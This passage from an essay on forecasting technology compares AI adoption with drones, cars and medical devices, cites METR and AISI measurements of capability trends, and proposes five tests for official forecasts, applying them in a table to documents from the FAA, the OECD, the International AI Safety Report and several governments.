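Many of the old delays came from steps that downloadable software does not need. A combat drone needs a factory, a budget line, flight tests and trained crews, whereas a company can offer a finished model to millions of people on the day of release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years. Forecasters also underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. Todd reports that most expected AI to help with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent.

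Automatic translation, image search and cheap processors arrived on time or early, and hand-launched drones exceeded the Pentagon's plans. This suggests that AI software resembles the technologies that official planners underestimated, and that the rule "expect it late" came from a different kind of product.

Software that has to be approved or trusted still faces some of the old obstacles. AI that diagnoses as accurately as a doctor in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely, because regulators must approve it and physicians must learn to work with it. AI has also progressed more slowly in driving, where Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of tasks it can handle was doubling every 20 months, almost three times the doubling time for software engineering. Forecasts for cars and medical devices should therefore still allow for delay, even if their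 software improves as quickly as other software.

Tests of AI may also fail to measure what a job requires. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November and added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

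Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works, and none met its standard for an employee. This is one small organisation's work, and models have quickly closed earlier gaps of this kind. But the result illustrates a present-day version of the mistake the Pentagon made in 2005. Its planners could estimate when human-equivalent computer hardware would arrive, but had no way to estimate when computers would have the skill to match.

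Collaborative combat aircraft depend on both software and procurement. Software has flown a fighter in mock dogfights since 2023 and will probably keep improving faster than any official schedule assumes. The aircraft must still go through production, testing and yearly budgets, the stages that delayed the older programmes. The adjusted date of about 2035 applies to those stages.

### Five tests for an official forecast

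The old roadmaps suggest five questions that a reader can ask of any official forecast, without needing to know the technology.

1. Does it name a year? "Beyond 2020" could never fail.
2. Could a stranger tell whether it came true? That takes a threshold, such as a number of aircraft in service or a success rate on named tasks.
3. Do its authors revise it in public, with the old figure beside the new one and a reason for the change? The Pentagon's planners rarely did.
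4. Can outsiders score it? They need the data as well as the wording.
5. Could its authors afford to be wrong? An office that needs the date to win money has less reason to give a late one.

| Document | Dated | Measurable | Revised in public | Open to outside scoring | Separate from budget advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA fleet forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
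| AISI trends report | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| OECD scenarios | Yes | Partly | Not yet | Partly | Yes |
| US Air Force drone schedule | Loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain's self-driving timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Japan's robot target | Yes | Partly | Not yet | Partly | No |
| China's AI targets | Yes | No | Not yet | No | No |

The FAA's fleet forecast comes closest to passing all five, although it barely covers autonomy. The agency publishes it every year, registers the aircraft being counted, and presents each new forecast beside the latest total.

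Among the documents about AI itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does best. It gives years and a success rate for its projection, and METR publishes the measurements needed to check it. Its weakness is that the projection holds only "if the trend continues", and Bengio and colleagues don't say how likely that is. The terms "hours-long" and "days-long" are also imprecise. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported in November that the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gave no success rate, so his figure doesn't show whether the forecast for 2030 has already come true.

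AISI handled revision best, publishing its old and new doubling times together within months and admitting that newer models had outpaced both. But it keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat them. It also declines to give dates, saying in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) that its evidence could not show when AI would reach particular thresholds. That is honest, but a minister who has to plan for 2028 must extrapolate the trend without AISI's help.

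The OECD scenarios are useful for checking whether a policy would work in very different futures. They can't show which future a government should prepare for first, because they range from stagnation to machines that surpass people and so include almost any outcome. If the OECD gave each scenario even a rough probability, outsiders could score the forecasts in 2030.
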